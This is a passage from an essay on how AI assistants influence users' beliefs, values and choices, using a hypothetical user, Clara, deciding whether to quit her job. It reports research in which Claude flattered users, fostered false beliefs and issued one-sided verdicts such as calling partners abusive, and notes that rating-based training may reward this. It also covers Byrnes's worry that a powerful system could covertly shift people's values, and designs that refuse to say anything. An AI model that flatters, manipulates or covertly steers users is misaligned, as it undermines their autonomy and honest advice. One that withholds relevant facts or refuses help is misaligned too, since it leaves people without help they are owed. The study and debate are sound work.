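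These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and they are averages over all kinds of use, including a great deal of programming. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Work and careers were the second most common subject of distorted action, after personal relationships.

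The grading was rough. More than 95% of Claude's grades came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so if Clara resigned on the assistant's advice and regretted it, they would have missed her regret unless she mentioned it in the same chat.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average in all three categories. So did those in which users seemed to have taken on false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have adopted judgments or taken actions that weren't really theirs, partly because the researchers had identified those cases by looking for regret. Users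 rate the assistant lower when they notice the problem than when they are still taken in.

A company that trains on such ratings will therefore tend to get more of that behaviour unless another part of the training counteracts it. Anthropic also uses a preference model, a second model that scores answers and helps to train the assistant. The researchers used 360 invented prompts to test a version built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgment.

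Sharma and colleagues' study comes closest of all this evidence to measuring displaced ends, but a false belief usually affects a person's means. If Clara wrongly thinks that her manager is plotting against her, she may start looking for work sooner, but she still wants the same things from a job. Value judgment is the category nearest to displaced ends, and the researchers found no confirmed case in that category in the December conversations. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who has adopted an assistant's values has little reason to complain about them.

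### Letting it decide

Some users in the study asked Claude what to text a partner, sent the reply word for word and came back for the next one. A few soon expressed regret, in phrases such as "It wasn't me." But Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. When Clara lets her dentist decide about fillings, it doesn't harm her ends.

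We can also apply Garnett's test for the deferential wife to Clara. If she would have stayed as readily as she left had the assistant said the opposite, she has handed the decision over. Even if the assistant, unlike the wife's husband, wants nothing from her, following its advice differs from tossing a coin. Someone who tosses a coin about her career knows that she hasn't settled the question on its merits, but Clara has a page of reasons that she can repeat to her sister, and she may come to think that she worked them out herself.

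Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people tended to follow the assistant's bias, both in what they wrote and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched the view they already held, and 30% when it didn't.

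Habitual reliance can also weaken a skill or keep people from learning it. In another study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students gave good comments on each other's work with an AI system's help, then wrote shorter and vaguer ones without it. Some lost skills, such as mental arithmetic, don't matter to most people. But Clara will have to decide what she wants from her work several more times, and she will find it harder if she is out of practice.

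### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody knows how to say precisely what it means for an assistant to help people achieve their goals without manipulating them. People's goals are partly unsettled, and what others tell them can change those goals. Clara wants both security and work she can be proud of, but she has never decided which matters more. Remembering her father, who hated his job for forty years, might lead her to put pride in her work first, while looking at her mortgage might lead her to choose security. The assistant can't work out from an instruction to serve her goals which of these to bring up.

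Byrnes thinks we ordinarily distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence using a mistaken idea of free will, in which a person's will causes things but is not itself caused. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act past her to Bob's will and say he manipulated her. But all our decisions have earlier causes in our biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better an AI system could predict a person, the less sense it would make for the system to treat some of that person's choices as starting with them.

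Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. For example, they buy books on how to "win friends", not on how to "manipulate people into liking them". He fears that a powerful system with a strong goal of its own could gradually shift people's values and classify everything it did as helpful counsel.

The argument about free will seems too quick, because philosophical accounts of manipulation don't generally need an uncaused will. Noggle asks whether an influence induces mistakes, and Gerald Dworkin asks whether it undermines a person's ability to reflect. Ann's love of philosophy had causes just as Beth's did, yet only Beth has a complaint against the dean. Being able to predict someone doesn't erase the difference between manipulation and other influence either. Clara's sister may know exactly what Clara will do when she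 hears that the furniture company is bankrupt, but telling her is not manipulation.

His point about unsettled goals is harder to answer. Like the sisters who would each have been content with whatever pension default they got, Clara might be equally happy in five years whether she stayed or left. The assistant could not then use her goals to choose between two honest ways of advising her. Some cases are still clear, though, because however unsettled she is about security and pride, she did not come to the careers website to help it meet its sales target.

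Byrnes also needs more from a definition than someone judging careers websites does. He wants one that engineers could build into the motives of a much more capable system, exact enough that the system couldn't find a way round it. He declines to comment on how his argument applies to today's language models. A rule that people can enforce against a company may still protect Clara even if it is useless for his purpose.

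In the first reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter argues that an exact definition must exist. Any general intelligence has to split large problems into smaller ones, the commenter reasons, and the parts working on the smaller problems must not take one another over, so there must be some way to cooperate without manipulation. Byrnes answers that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on the smaller one. The commenter admits that the argument, even if correct, doesn't supply the definition.

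### Approval, openness and help with reasoning

One possible test is that an assistant's influence on Clara is legitimate if she would endorse it on reflection. Byrnes discusses an idealised version of this test, in which counsel moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulation moves her away from it. He finds this worth considering, but he isn't sure that such reflection would have a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train a system to aim at it.

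Clara's actual approval is much easier to find out, but the thumbs-up ratings show how little it can prove, because the influence may have produced the approval, as in Beth's case. Byrnes suggests in a footnote that people should judge an influence beforehand. An assistant could ask Clara at the start, "If I think you're making a mistake, do you want me to say so?" She would probably say yes, which rules out flattery, and she would be unlikely to agree to a secret sales pitch. But she might sincerely agree to let the assistant run her life, so this standard protects her least against habit.

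Openness about goals works best as a safeguard against the operator. Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their definition of rational persuasion, along with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. If the careers website disclosed that it earns money when people take the course, Clara could discount its advice or ask somewhere else. A regulator could also check the disclosure against the operator's instructions.

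Flattery is harder to disclose, because nobody gave the assistant a secret instruction to flatter. A notice that it tends to agree with people would be true, but most users would soon stop noticing it. Knowing the goal also doesn't help Clara check 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though a label naming who stood to profit might be more effective.

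Buijsman and colleagues want systems to support people's own reasoning. They think a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They recommend warnings when a system is likely to be unreliable, regular practice without it, and "positive friction", small obstacles that make people stop and think. They would also give the person and the machine separate jobs, instead of having the person correct the machine's work. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and either could send a patient for more tests. Together they caught more cancers than the usual two radiologists. By contrast, management consultants solved problems markedly worse when a language model wrote the first draft.

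Clara's assistant could work out how many months her savings would last, and Clara could write down what she would miss about the job before reading any advice. This seems the best protection against habit. It would also help against flattery, because she would have written down her own reasons before anyone praised her.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that we need more evidence on whether friction makes people reflect. Whoever designs the questions can also steer the answers. The careers website could ask Clara to reflect for half an hour on everything she hates about accounts, and she would still do all the reasoning herself. So supporting her reasoning works only if she also knows whose aims the questions serve.

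Another of their suggestions could make flattery worse. They propose systems that adapt to each user's values, so that people from cultures the designers overlooked don't have to adapt to the machine. The aim is good, but it is hard to tell Clara's values from her mood on one bad evening, and a system that adapts to her mood will just agree with her.

### Saying too little

A cautious company might build an assistant that tries not to influence anyone. Byrnes discusses a stopgap by Max Harms that would penalise an AI system for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage the system from even talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the drawback is greater still, because plain facts can change what people want.

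Suppose Clara's contract entitles her to a £6,000 bonus if she is still employed on 1 March, five weeks away, and she has forgotten about it. Or suppose the company is about to open an office in Lisbon, where she has always wanted to live. The bonus bears on when she should leave, and Lisbon might make her want to stay. An assistant that mentioned neither would have influenced her less, but not knowing would not give her any more control over her life.

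Refusing to give an opinion can fail people too. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues graded as most likely to distort value judgments, Claude called users' partners "abusive" and told them to leave. It had heard only one side, and some of those verdicts must have been wrong. But if Tonya had described her partner to a friend, and he had only asked what she valued in a relationship, he would have let her down. The researchers say that safety should come before empowerment in a crisis, and that they mainly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Yet their test of the preference model counts an answer as disempowering if it directly gives a user the value judgment they asked for, but doesn't count a refusal. A company that trained its assistant to give fewer answers of the kind the test counts could end up with one that responds to every hard question by asking users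 to decide for themselves.

Byrnes wants something like a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight. He therefore rejects the otherwise attractive idea of an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. He doubts that anyone can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

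Such an adviser does try to change Clara's mind, as the careers website does. But it would drop its point about the bonus if she showed it that the company had cancelled the payment, whereas the website's assistant would look for another reason to sell her its course even if she showed that the course wouldn't get her a job.

Clara could also check for flattery herself by giving the same facts in two new conversations, sounding eager to leave in one and reluctant in the other. Some difference in the advice would be reasonable, since how she feels about the job bears on whether she should keep it. But the assistant should estimate that her savings would last the same number of months in both, and it shouldn't omit the risks of leaving because she sounds keen. A good assistant could tell her she would do better to wait until March, explain why, and add that it can't judge how hard five more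 weeks would be for her, and she might still resign in the morning.
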